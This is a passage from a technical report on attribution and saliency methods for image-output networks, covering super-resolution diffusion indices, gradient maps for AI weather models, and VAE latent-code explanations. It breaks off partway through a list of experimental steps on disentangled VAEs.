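The blurred baseline has a weakness similar to that of the black one. If blurring leaves a pixel unchanged, as it does in the middle of a large flat area, the second factor is zero and so is the attribution, even though the network may rely on that area being flat. For display, Gu and Dong take absolute values, which removes the distinction between pixels that add texture and pixels that suppress it.

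They considered other classifier methods and found reasons against each. For example, class activation mapping, the basis of Grad-CAM, relies on classifiers' global pooling layers, which average each feature channel over the whole image. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of the input, but noise badly damages a super-resolution network's output. They expected occlusion and similar methods to fail because these networks are very sensitive to altered inputs.

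### The diffusion index

To compare many networks, Gu and Dong needed a number as well as a picture. They took the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, and applied it to the absolute attributions $a_i$ of the $n$ input pixels. The coefficient is the average difference between two pixels, taken over all pairs, divided by twice the mean attribution $\bar a$:

$$G = \frac{1}{2\bar a}\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}|a_i - a_j|, \qquad \mathrm{DI} = 100\,(1 - G)$$

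DI is the diffusion index. If $k$ of the $n$ pixels share all the attribution equally, the formula gives $100\,k/n$, the percentage of pixels involved. An index of 18.6 is therefore equivalent to an even split among 18.6% of the pixels.

Shuffling the pixels of a map would not change the index, so the index measures how widely a network's attribution spreads over pixels but not how far away those pixels are.

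For their main experiment, Gu and Dong sampled more than 30,000 crops of 256 by 256 pixels and picked 150 on which networks did badly on average and differed strongly from each other. They measured quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the output gets closer to the true image. The average PSNR was 20.87 dB on these 150 images, compared with 28.59 and 24.12 dB on the two collections that the crops came from.

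Gu and Dong tested 48 networks at fourfold enlargement. The logarithm of the diffusion index had correlations above 0.8 with both PSNR and a measure of perceptual similarity. They concluded that networks that use information from more pixels tend to produce better results.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because 30 of the 48 networks were larger and smaller versions of just two designs, FSRCNN and EDSR. Bigger versions of FSRCNN used more pixels and also produced better images, and their size could explain both. Individual networks fit the trend less well:

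| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | Diffusion index | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSRCNN | 17 × 17 | 0.8 | 20.30 |
| CARN | 45 × 45 | 1.8 | 21.27 |
| EDSR | 75 × 75 | 3.0 | 20.96 |
| RRDBNet | 703 × 703 | 13.4 | 20.96 |
| RNAN | whole image | 13.2 | 21.91 |
| RCAN | whole image | 16.6 | 22.20 |
| SAN | whole image | 18.6 | 22.55 |

RRDBNet had an index more than four times as high as EDSR's but the same PSNR, while CARN had a higher PSNR and a lower index than both. RNAN's receptive field covers the whole image, but its index was no higher than RRDBNet's. Gu and Dong concluded that existing networks already had large enough receptive fields and that enlarging them further would have little effect.

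A network could also draw on many pixels and still produce the wrong texture, as SAN and another network, DRLN, did in one example. LAM cannot detect this error because its detector measures how much texture the patch contains without comparing it with the true image. The index also depended on the image. It was high for regular stripes and grids, where distant parts of the image repeat the pattern in the patch, and low for people and animals.

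### Did the correlation hold?

Gu and Dong published these results in 2021, before transformers became common in super-resolution. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw on distant parts of an image. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Activating More Pixels in Image Super-Resolution Transformer*, applied LAM to SwinIR, a transformer with a higher average PSNR than the convolutional network RCAN. They expected SwinIR to use more pixels than RCAN, but in their example it used fewer.

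They still thought that using a wider area of the input would help, since SwinIR did worse than RCAN on some images. When they doubled the width of SwinIR's attention windows from 8 to 16, its PSNR rose from 27.45 to 27.81 dB on Urban100, a set of building photographs, but by only 0.03 dB on the more varied photographs of BSD100. This fits Gu and Dong's observation about stripes and grids, because a distant part of the same façade can supply detail that a distant patch of fur cannot.

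The best evidence that more is not always better comes from *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps* (2024). Hu, Gu and colleagues replaced one 8 by 8 patch of the input at a time with patches from other photographs and recorded how the PSNR of the target region changed. The replacements had the same loss of resolution as the original, which kept the altered input close to what the network had seen in training. Gu had also co-written the LAM paper, which warned about altered inputs.

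On the same 150 images, 38% of patches improved the result of the transformer X-Restormer and 28% made it worse. For EDSR the figures were 8% and 3%, and for the early network SRCNN they were 3% and 0.1%. In the networks where more patches helped, more patches also did harm. In one image, a single patch lowered SAN's PSNR by 4.98 dB. In another test, adjusting one pixel in the patch most harmful to RCAN improved RCAN's PSNR by 5.13 dB.

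Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between correlation, which LAM shows, and causation. But LAM also tracks how the network's output responds to its input. A more important difference is the target score, which is the amount of texture for LAM and closeness to the true image for their maps. A patch that makes the network draw the wrong stripes can therefore score highly in LAM and negatively in their maps.

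About 42% of patches had an effect, good or bad, when SwinIR performed super-resolution, but only 7% did when it removed noise. A low diffusion index may therefore be appropriate for a denoiser.

Recent papers on super-resolution networks still often present a high index as a merit. *HIMOSA* (2025), on satellite and aerial images, takes its network's higher index as a sign that the network focuses better on meaningful context. *Emulating Self-attention with Convolution for Efficient Image Super-Resolution* (2025) replaces most of a transformer's attention layers with convolutions, and cites its network's index, the highest in its comparison, as evidence that the network still captures long-range dependencies. The index alone cannot support such a claim because it ignores distance, though the accompanying map can.

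*VoDaSuRe* (2026) tested eight networks on three-dimensional scans of materials such as wood and bone and found "no clear correlation between DI and performance". All eight had a higher DI on the new scans than on medical ones, yet produced much worse images. At fourfold enlargement, the best PSNR on the new scans was 19.08 dB, even when the low-resolution input was a shrunken copy of the original, while the best networks reached at least 35 dB on medical scans. Gu and Dong's correlation therefore looks more like a property of the networks they tested than a general rule.

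LAM can be useful without the index. *MultiAltitudeSR* (2026) applied a variant to drone photographs of farmland, also with a blurred baseline and a target that measures fine detail. It reports the radius around the map's centre that contains half of the attribution, which, unlike the index, measures distance. The radius shrank from 15.3 pixels at an altitude of 20 metres to 5.4 pixels at 70 metres. If the width of ground covered by each pixel grows in proportion to altitude, the radius on the ground increased by only about a quarter, so the network was using a similar area of field at both altitudes.

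### Depth maps and the choice of region

LAM's standard test looks only at the centre of each image, and another patch could give a different answer. Networks that estimate depth from a photograph show how much this can matter. One approach looks for a single map that explains the whole output. *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) summarises a method by Hu, Zhang and Okatani that finds a mask $m$ covering as much of the photograph as possible while the depth map stays almost the same:

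$$\min_m\ \ell\big(N(x),\, N(x \otimes m)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\lVert m\rVert_1$$

$N$ is the depth network, $\ell$ measures the difference between two depth maps, and here $\otimes$ multiplies each of the $n$ pixels by its mask value. The second term penalises every pixel that the mask lets through, with a weight of $\lambda$. A small number of pixels was enough for accurate depth estimates. However, the mask does not show which pixels are needed for which part of the depth map.

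Fischer and colleagues examined this question for the Depth Anything networks, versions 1 and 2, on 110 underwater photographs. As described in the previous section, their maps for different target regions overlapped only partly. Of the 10% of input pixels that most influenced a region, a large share lay outside it, so the networks relied heavily on the rest of the scene. Even so, hiding a region affected its predicted depth more, per pixel, than hiding other regions did.

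The results also depended on how Fischer and colleagues grouped pixels into regions. When they grouped pixels by content, hiding the water changed the estimated depth of the fish more than hiding the fish changed that of the water. When they grouped pixels by estimated distance, hiding nearer parts usually affected farther parts more than the reverse. Water is often the farthest thing in the scene, so the two groupings suggest different patterns, although the analysis by distance also separated increases in estimated depth from decreases. They list having to choose regions in advance as a limitation of their work.

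Occlusion can explain any number of target regions from one set of runs, because each altered input yields a complete new depth map. Gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each region, and LAM needs 100 per region. A 256 by 256 output has 256 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a LAM for every patch would take 25,600 backward passes. These maps would still explain only edges and texture, and using another detector would require another full set.

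### Weather forecasts

Weather researchers usually have a reason to choose one region and one quantity, such as the wind along a coast that a storm is about to hit. They were doing this kind of analysis long before AI forecasts, using the adjoint of a physical weather model, which multiplies by the transpose of the model's Jacobian. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* explains that the adjoint carries gradients from one output quantity back to all inputs in a single pass, much like a backward pass in a neural network. Adjoints of physical models are hard to build, but neural networks come with the necessary derivatives.

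Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, compared the two for Xynthia, a cyclone that killed more than 50 people in Europe in 2010. Their AI model, SFNO, takes 73 global fields of variables such as wind and humidity and returns the same fields six hours later. They ran it six times in a row to get a 36-hour forecast, and their target score was the mean kinetic energy of the wind over the $N$ grid points of the Bay of Biscay:

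$$K = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\left(u_i^2 + v_i^2\right)$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the eastward and northward wind at point $i$. Computing the gradient with respect to the starting fields took minutes on an ordinary processor. The gradient was largest along a narrow band of moist air west of Portugal, and closely resembled the result an earlier study obtained with the adjoint of a physical model. Changing the starting fields in the direction of the gradient strengthened the storm, and the opposite change weakened it by a similar amount.

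The match was not perfect, because SFNO's map also showed an influence from high in the atmosphere for which Baño-Medina and colleagues knew of no physical reason. They compared the maps by eye because the two models had different variables, grids and starting data. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) reports that an earlier study found unphysical behaviour in the gradients of GraphCast and another model, NeuralGCM, especially in vertical cross-sections.

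*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes such maps easier to produce and read for the Aurora weather model. The user picks a point or a rectangle on the map. For a forecast of humidity about 1,500 metres above sea level around Zurich, integrated gradients assigned a positive contribution to warm air southeast of the city and a negative one to an area near Lyon. In most tests, the attributions summed to within about 1% of the total that completeness requires. For later forecast times, the important areas moved upwind towards western France and northern Spain, which is plausible but does not prove that the model uses the right physics.

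Plain gradients can be too noisy to read, even with a sensible target. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) took rainfall over the Paris region as its target and examined the influence of high-altitude wind. The gradient map was scattered, fine noise, and the SmoothGrad map was still fragmented. The paper's own method produced a coherent area over northern France. This smoother map is easier to interpret but not necessarily more accurate.

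Generative models produce a forecast from noise in stages, so the gradient has to be carried back through all of them. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) does this, then checks the gradient by changing the input slightly and running the model again. Agreement shows that the gradient correctly describes the model's response, though the model may still misrepresent the climate.

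Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) separated these two questions in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, using a simulated fluid heated from below. They trained four networks on the same simulation and built an adjoint of the simulation to provide a correct map for comparison. The target was the mean temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead.

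All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps, but their gradient maps differed far more. The average cosine similarity with the adjoint's map was about 0.8 for the best network, IFactFormer-RB, about 0.5 for AFNO, and only about 0.3 for FNO and the Swin Transformer, although the Swin Transformer's forecasts were the second most accurate. The networks differed in the same way for other target regions and longer forecasts. Each network's gradients still predicted its own response to small changes well, so the maps described the networks correctly and the errors lay in what the networks had learned about the fluid.

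## Can one explain the latent code instead?

An autoencoder's decoder receives the image only through the latent code, so one can take the target score from the code instead of the output image. For a VAE with 32 latent variables, only 32 backward passes are needed to get a map for every variable, however large the output image is. The user still has to choose a target, which can be one latent variable, the sum of all of them, or a direction in the latent space that represents a concept such as smiling.

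### VAE attention

Liu and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM to VAEs and called the results attention maps, although they have nothing to do with the attention mechanism in transformers. Grad-CAM weights each feature channel by the average gradient of a class score. Liu and colleagues put a latent variable $z_j$ in the place of the class score:

$$\alpha^j_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M^j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^j_k A^k\Big)$$

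Here $A^k$ is a feature channel of the encoder's last convolutional layer, and $T$ is the number of positions in it. This gives one map for each latent variable. Liu and colleagues average these maps to get a single map for the whole code.

Averaging the gradient over the positions in a channel throws away information about position. Suppose a latent variable compares the left half of the image with the right half, so that its gradient is 0.5 everywhere on the left and −0.5 everywhere on the right, in every channel. Each average is then zero, so the map is blank even though the variable depends on the whole image. The averaging does less harm in a classifier, where the score for "dog" should rise wherever the dog is.

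### Locating anomalies

Liu and colleagues used their maps mainly to find anomalies. They trained a VAE on normal images only. The KL term in the loss pulls the codes of these images towards the standard normal distribution, so an abnormal image's code should lie further from that distribution. Their target score was the sum of the latent means, $s = \sum_j \mu_j$, for which they computed one map with the same pooling and weighting as before. They also proposed a score based on the difference between the test image's latent distribution and that of all the normal images.

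They first trained a model on handwritten ones and showed it other digits. For a seven, the map highlighted the bar at the top, which a one lacks. They then tested the method on UCSD Ped1, a set of videos from a fixed camera above a footpath, where the anomalies include cars and bicycles. They measured pixel AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scoring each pixel by the difference between the input and the VAE's output gave 0.86. The attention maps gave 0.89, 0.92 or 0.91, depending on which of the encoder's three convolutional layers they used.

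The results were mixed on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, some with defects such as scratches or dents. The maps reached a pixel AUROC of 0.98 for hazelnuts but only 0.74 for capsules. An older autoencoder that compared input and output by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of local patterns instead of single pixels, reached 0.94 for capsules. A high AUROC can also overstate how well a map locates defects, because most pixels in a photograph are normal and easy to rank below a defect. For leather the AUROC was 0.95, but even at the best threshold, the marked region and the true defect shared only 24% of their combined area.

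Liu and colleagues described their results as state of the art in 2020, but newer methods have since overtaken them. In *Noise & Pattern*, Bauer and Müller (2025) paste artificial defects into normal photographs and train an autoencoder to repair them. They also add weak noise to both the input and the target, which pulls the Jacobian towards the identity matrix and helps normal areas come out unchanged. Their anomaly map is a smoothed difference between input and output, the same basic approach that Liu and colleagues outperformed on the footpath videos. Its mean pixel AUROC on MVTec AD is 0.994, compared with about 0.86 for the VAE attention maps.

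| Category | VAE attention (2020) | SSIM autoencoder | Bauer and Müller (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazelnut | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.996 |
| Leather | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.998 |
| Bottle | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.993 |
| Zipper | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.997 |
| Capsule | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.993 |

Good methods are now hard to tell apart on MVTec AD, as Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) note in *SuperADD*. Its successor, MVTec AD 2, includes changes in lighting and barely visible defects, and is far from solved. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) tested a method that rebuilds an image's features from a few typical normal ones. Its pixel AUROC was 0.985 on MVTec AD and 0.88 on MVTec AD 2. For deciding only whether an image contained a defect, its AUROC was 0.997 on MVTec AD and 0.634 on MVTec AD 2. Roming and colleagues compare each patch of a photograph with a store of normal patches. They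 reached F1 scores of 57.4% and 54.4% on the two hidden test sets of MVTec AD 2, compared with 53.8% and 51.4% for the previous year's best entry. The F1 score combines the share of marked pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the method marks. None of these newer methods uses the gradient of a latent variable.

The gradients may also have contributed little to the older results. *Constrained unsupervised anomaly segmentation* (2022) trained a VAE on normal brain scans and compared its Grad-CAM maps with maps that left out the gradient weights. The maps looked much alike, and the weights seemed to do little more than rescale the values. If this holds for other data, the maps mark places where the encoder's filters respond strongly, regardless of how those responses affect the latent variables. Locating anomalies well would then be weak evidence that the maps explain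 the latent code. The released code for the original experiments covered only the digits, so *Paper Replication*, a report for the 2020 ML Reproducibility Challenge, had to add models and test code for the other anomaly experiments.

### Pushing the maps apart

Liu and colleagues also used the maps during training. They wanted a disentangled code, in which each latent variable follows one property of the image, such as the size of an object. Their extra loss term measures how much the maps $M^a$ and $M^b$ of two latent variables overlap:

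$$L_{AD} = \frac{2\sum_{u,v}\min\big(M^a_{uv},\,M^b_{uv}\big)}{\sum_{u,v}\big(M^a_{uv} + M^b_{uv}\big)}$$

It is 1 if the two maps are identical and 0 if they share no active position. Liu and colleagues added it to the loss of FactorVAE, a VAE that penalises statistical dependence between latent variables. They tested the combination on dSprites, a set of 737,280 small images of simple shapes. The best disentanglement score rose from about 0.82 to 0.90, with a similar reconstruction error. A β-VAE, which gives more weight to the KL part, reached 0.73.

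The improvement is somewhat surprising, because separate properties can affect the same part of an image. Changing a square's size or rotation moves the same edges, so a perfectly disentangled code could have two maps that overlap almost completely. The higher score shows that the extra term helped on this dataset, but not that non-overlapping maps indicate a good code.

### Concept saliency maps

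A single latent variable seldom has a name, but a direction in the latent space can have one. Brocki and Chung construct such a direction from examples. They encode a set of images that have some attribute, such as a smile, and a set that lack it, and subtract the average codes:

$$c = \frac{1}{n^+}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{with}} z(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{n^-}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{without}} z(x)$$

The result $c$ is the concept vector. An image's concept score is the dot product $S = c\cdot z(x)$, which is high if the image's code points in the same direction as $c$. The saliency map is the gradient of this score with respect to the input pixels:

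$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j c_j\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The map is a sum of the rows of the encoder's Jacobian, weighted by the entries of the concept vector. Because it is computed all the way back to the pixels, it is much finer than a Grad-CAM map. The method requires no retraining, and the user can define any concept for which there are examples.

Brocki and Chung trained a VAE with 400 latent variables on CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of faces labelled for 40 attributes. They plotted two modified versions of the gradient, since the plain gradient tends to be noisy. Guided backpropagation passes back only positive gradients, and Rectified Gradient passes back a gradient only if its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. For smiling, guided backpropagation emphasised the mouth and chin, and Rectified Gradient emphasised the teeth and cheeks.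 The maps for hats highlighted the hat, but in one photograph they also highlighted the teeth and parts of a tennis racket, which were bright.

Dark features often failed to show up. In the map for eyeglasses, the right area of the face lit up but the glasses stayed dark. To find out why, Brocki and Chung pasted blue squares into some photographs and black squares into others. In both cases the concept score clearly separated photographs with a square from those without one, so the latent code contained the information. But the map highlighted the blue square and marked only parts of the black square's edges. They concluded that the fault lay in how the gradients were calculated, not in the concept score.

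Brocki and Chung also cite a proof that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, so a map can resemble a face even if the score depends on little of that face. The choice of examples also affects the concept vector. In CelebA, "wearing lipstick" and "heavy makeup" usually occur together, so a concept vector for one will contain much of the other.

The second application was to spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at many points in a slice of tissue. Brocki and Chung used data from a mouse olfactory bulb, with up to 16,573 genes measured at 267 spots. They represented each gene as a 32-by-32-pixel image showing where in the tissue it is active. There were no labels, so they started from three genes known to be active in particular layers of the tissue. For each, they found the 50 genes with the most similar latent codes and used the average code as the concept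 vector for that layer.

They then computed maps for three other genes. For the gene *Itm2b* and the concept "granular cell layer", the map highlighted the inner part of the tissue, where that layer lies, and the outer layers almost vanished. The other two maps also matched their layers. Brocki and Chung judged the match by eye. In the face photographs, the same procedure had tended to highlight bright regions, so a layer could stand out partly because the gene is very active there, which is already visible in the measurements without a VAE.

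### Attri-VAE

Another approach is to give the latent variables names before training. Cetin, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Attri-VAE*, did this for magnetic resonance images of the heart. They assigned attributes such as the volume of the left ventricle, the thickness of the heart wall and the patient's age to one latent variable each. An extra loss term compares every pair of images $m$ and $n$ in a training batch:

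$$\Big|\tanh\!\big(\delta\,(z_j^{(m)} - z_j^{(n)})\big) - \mathrm{sgn}\big(a^{(m)} - a^{(n)}\big)\Big|$$

Here $a$ is the attribute and $z_j$ is its latent variable. The sign function returns 1 if the attribute is larger in image $m$ and −1 if it is smaller, and the hyperbolic tangent maps the difference between the latent values to between −1 and 1. Suppose heart $m$ has the larger ventricle and $\delta = 10$, the value Cetin and colleagues used. The penalty is about 0.005 if the latent value of $m$ is larger by 0.3, and about 1.995 if it is smaller by 0.3. To keep the penalty low, the latent variable must order the images as the attribute does. A further loss term trains a small classifier to tell from the code whether the patient has had a heart attack.

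Cetin and colleagues trained the model on 70 people and tested it on 30. They scored how well one latent variable predicts an attribute, with 1 as the maximum. Wall thickness scored 0.95, compared with 0.10 in a β-VAE, which has no named variables. They then changed one latent variable at a time and decoded the result. As they raised the variable for ventricle volume, the ventricle in the image grew.

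Cetin and colleagues also used Liu and colleagues' method to compute a map for each named variable. The maps for shape attributes were strongest in the parts of the heart that changed most in the decoded images. The maps for texture attributes were weaker, and some were hard to interpret or check. They warn that other studies have found saliency maps for medical images unreliable, and they want further tests before anyone relies on theirs.

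### What the decoder does with the code

All of these maps end at the latent code, so they describe only the encoder. In the four-cell autoencoder from earlier in the report, the second latent variable, $z_2$, compares the two halves of the image and has the gradient map (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). If we replace the decoder with one that sets every output cell to $z_1/2$, the output for the input $(4, 2, 1, 1)$ changes from $(3, 3, 1, 1)$ to $(2, 2, 2, 2)$. The map for $z_2$ stays the same, even though $z_2$ no longer affects the output.

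In Attri-VAE, for example, the latent variables for sex and age predicted these attributes very well, with scores of 0.98 and 0.93, but changing them made no visible difference to the decoded heart. A map for the age variable could show which parts of the scan the encoder used to estimate age, but it would not show that the decoder makes almost no use of that estimate.

Cetin and colleagues suggest that their loss term has trouble with attributes that have only two values, and that the effects of age cannot be separated from changes in the heart's shape. The way they trained the model may also have contributed. In an ordinary VAE, the KL penalty discourages the latent code from keeping information that the decoder ignores, but the attribute term and the classifier in Attri-VAE reward keeping it anyway.

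One can test the decoder separately by changing the code and decoding it, as Cetin and colleagues did. Brocki and Chung added the concept vector for smiling to the code of a face, and the decoded face smiled while its other features stayed mostly the same. This shows that the decoder responds to the concept, but it does not connect particular input pixels to particular output pixels. Connecting them requires multiplying the encoder's derivatives by the decoder's, which gives the full Jacobian again.

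### The sign of a latent variable is arbitrary

A latent variable in a VAE has no natural direction, unlike a class score, where a higher value means more evidence for the class. If we reverse the signs of the encoder weights that produce the mean $\mu_j$ and the decoder weights applied to $z_j$ in any trained VAE, the two changes cancel, so decoding the mean gives the same image as before. The distribution of sampled outputs also stays the same, because the noise in $z_j$ is symmetric around zero. The KL term doesn't change either, because it depends only on $\mu_j^2$ and $\sigma_j$. Both models therefore have exactly the same loss, and which one training produces depends on chance.

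The attention maps do change. Suppose the encoder's last layer has two feature channels with four positions each, $A^1 = (3, 1, 0, 0)$ and $A^2 = (0, 0, 1, 2)$, and the latent variable has a weight of 1 for the first channel and −1 for the second. The weighted sum is $(3, 1, -1, -2)$, and setting negative values to zero gives the map $(3, 1, 0, 0)$. The flip reverses the sign of both weights, which changes the map to $(0, 0, 1, 2)$. The two models return the same images, but their maps for this variable are nonzero at entirely different positions. The average of the maps over all latent variables changes too.

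The summed score for anomalies has the same problem. If an abnormal image has the latent means $(2, -2)$, their sum is 0, the same as for an average image with the means $(0, 0)$. Flipping the sign of the second variable changes the sum to 4. With 32 latent variables, more than four billion combinations of signs give the same reconstructions, but each has its own summed score.

This may be one reason why studies have disagreed on how to read such maps. An earlier method inverted its maps, so that low values marked an anomaly, but *Looking at the whole picture* (2021) found that anomalous regions produced stronger gradients and did not invert its maps. The methods may also have differed in other ways. Still, someone who trains an ordinary VAE and uses the summed score cannot know in advance whether anomalies will appear bright or disappear.

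One simple way to avoid the problem is to take the absolute value of the weighted sum instead of setting negative values to zero. This gives $(3, 1, 1, 2)$ for both versions of the example, but it no longer separates what raises the variable from what lowers it. For anomalies, a simple solution is to use the sum of the squared means, $\sum_j \mu_j^2$, which is 8 for both versions of the abnormal image and 0 for the average one. Rotating the latent space does not change this sum either. Concept saliency maps do not have the problem, because a flip changes the signs of both the latent variable and the concept vector's entry, so their product stays the same. In Attri-VAE, the loss term makes each named variable rise with its attribute, which fixes the sign for those variables but not for the rest of the code.

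## Does a map for a single latent variable show what that variable encodes?

A map for a single latent variable usually does not show what that variable encodes. It shows which input cells the encoder uses to compute the variable's value, and two variables can use the same cells to encode different things. Crabbé and van der Schaar found this problem even in VAEs designed to give each latent variable its own meaning. They also proposed a single map for the whole latent code, which removes the need to choose a variable.

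### Different variables with the same map

In the four-cell autoencoder, $z_1$ encodes overall brightness and $z_2$ encodes the contrast between left and right. Their gradient maps are

$$\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial x} = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5), \qquad \frac{\partial z_2}{\partial x} = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5,\ -0.5)$$

Plotted as absolute values, the two are identical.

The same thing can happen with shapes. An encoder might represent a white bar on a black background with one variable for the bar's position (the midpoint between its edges) and one for its width. Brightening the pixels just outside the left edge extends the bar, which moves the midpoint left and increases the width. Doing the same at the right edge moves the midpoint right and also increases the width. The maps for both variables therefore show the same two edges, even though each variable encodes only one property.

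The maps also depend on the choice of axes in the latent space. The four-cell model works equally well with two local latent variables, one for each half of the image. Apart from a constant factor, they come from rotating the latent space by 45 degrees and mirroring it:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2} = \frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2} = \frac{x_3+x_4}{\sqrt2}$$

The maps are now (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71). If the decoder undoes the rotation, the two versions give the same output for every input.

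### One map for the whole code

Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid this dependence on the axes by explaining all latent variables together. Their derivation starts with a classifier whose outputs $f_j(x)$ are class probabilities. Instead of explaining only the most probable class, one can add up the maps for all classes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$b_i = \sum_j f_j(x)\,a_i(f_j, x)$$

Here $a_i(f_j, x)$ is the attribution of input cell $i$ for output $j$. If one class has a probability close to 1, the result is close to the usual map for that class. With 1,000 classes this would take 1,000 maps, but many attribution methods are linear, which means that the map for a weighted sum of scores equals the weighted sum of their maps. A single map is then enough, with the target score

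$$g(x') = \sum_j f_j(x)\,f_j(x') = \langle f(x), f(x')\rangle$$

The attribution method varies the input $x'$ while the code $f(x)$ of the image we want to explain stays fixed. The formula does not require the outputs to be probabilities, so $f$ can also be an encoder. The score is then the inner product of two latent codes, and the resulting map is the label-free feature importance. Gradients and integrated gradients are linear and work with this score directly, but Grad-CAM is nonlinear because it sets negative values to zero.

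If the attribution method has the completeness property, the label-free scores add up to the squared length of the code, minus a constant:

$$\sum_i b_i = \lVert f(x)\rVert^2 - b_0$$

This follows from applying completeness to $g$, since $g(x) = \langle f(x), f(x)\rangle$. For integrated gradients with baseline image $\bar x$, the constant is $b_0 = \langle f(x), f(\bar x)\rangle$.

Rotating the latent space does not change the map, because a rotation $T$ leaves every inner product the same:

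$$\langle Tf(x),\, Tf(x')\rangle = \langle f(x), f(x')\rangle$$

The same is true of swapping or mirroring axes. It is not true of stretching them. For the input $(4, 2, 1, 1)$, the four-cell model has the code $(4, 2)$, and the label-free gradient is

$$4\cdot(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) + 2\cdot(0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5) = (3, 3, 1, 1)$$

If the encoder doubles $z_1$ and the decoder halves it, the model's output stays the same but the map becomes $(9, 9, 7, 7)$. The difference between the two halves of the image now looks much smaller. In a VAE, the KL penalty limits this rescaling because it favours a particular scale for each variable.

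Another problem is that the map $(3, 3, 1, 1)$ is the model's reconstruction of the image. The label-free gradient equals the reconstruction in every linear autoencoder that has no constant terms and whose decoder matrix is the transpose of its encoder matrix, so it only shows how bright each output cell is. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives $(12, 6, 1, 1)$, which adds up to $4^2 + 2^2 = 20$, as completeness requires, but also has its largest values at the brightest cells. A nonlinear encoder need not behave this way, but it makes sense to compare a label-free map with the image's brightness before interpreting it.

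The weights also deserve some caution. Crabbé and van der Schaar justify them by noting that with typical activation functions, an inactive neuron has the value zero and should not contribute. The latent means of a VAE, however, can be negative and tend to centre on zero. If a variable encodes horizontal position, a shape in the middle of the image may have a value close to zero. The label-free map then gives this variable almost no weight, although the encoder needed the shape's pixels to locate it.

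### Tests of the whole-code map

To test their maps, Crabbé and van der Schaar masked the highest-ranked parts of an input and measured how far the latent code moved:

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x_{\text{masked}})\rVert$$

They did this for a denoising autoencoder trained on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), an autoencoder for heartbeat recordings, and an encoder for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. This last encoder was trained with SimCLR, a method that needs no labels, to give similar codes to altered copies of the same photograph. In all three cases the code changed sharply when they masked the first few features and more slowly after that. It changed more than when they masked random features, and integrated gradients did best.

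This test is fairly easy to pass on the digits. Masking replaces a pixel with black, and most pixels in these images are already black, so masking random ones often changes nothing. A map that ranked pixels only by brightness would probably also beat the random order.

*Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) compares label-free maps with two methods that explain a code by hiding parts of the image. RELAX hides many random parts and records how similar the code remains. NEM-U trains a second network to produce a mask that hides as much as possible while keeping the code nearly the same. The paper scores each method by the share of its highest-ranked pixels that lie inside boxes people drew around objects. For a SimCLR encoder and photographs from the VOC dataset, label-free integrated gradients scored 0.53, NEM-U 0.69 and RELAX 0.71. RELAX took about 2 seconds per image, integrated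 gradients 0.07 and NEM-U, once trained, 0.002. However, the score rewards agreement with people about where the objects are, while the NEM-U maps suggest that the SimCLR encoder also uses the background.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also used label-free maps to compare encoders. They trained three autoencoders on the digits, one to reconstruct images, one to remove noise and one to fill in missing parts, and took a fourth encoder from a digit classifier. They computed the maps with Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that uses random baselines and random points between each baseline and the input. The correlations between maps from different encoders were only 0.31 to 0.44, about the same as between maps of where two people look in a picture. The classifier's maps differed from the autoencoders' maps no more than the autoencoders' maps differed from each other.

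They conclude that different training tasks do not produce interchangeable codes. But their comparison doesn't include a control, the correlation between two encoders trained on the same task from different random starting weights, so one can't tell how much of the difference comes from the task.

### Does disentanglement help?

A VAE's training does favour some axes over others. The encoder adds independent noise to each latent variable, so it cannot produce the correlated noise that rotating the code can create. For example, if the noise has a spread of 0.1 in $z_1$ and 0.5 in $z_2$, the noise in $u_1$ and $u_2$ has a correlation of −0.92. But the favoured axes need not correspond to meaningful properties. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for (Beta-)VAE Based Architectures* attributes the success of VAEs at disentanglement to a coincidence in the standard datasets, where the properties that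 generate the images cause variation along the directions that VAE training favours. Small changes to the images can hide this structure.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether disentanglement makes the maps of single latent variables easier to read. They used β-VAEs, which multiply the KL penalty by a factor β, and TC-VAEs, which apply the extra weight only to the part of the penalty that measures dependence between latent variables. The experiment had four steps:

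1. Train 20 VAEs of each type with β set to 1, 5 and 10, which makes 120 for MNIST and 120 for the simple shapes of dSprites. The VAEs have three latent variables for MNIST and six for dSprites.
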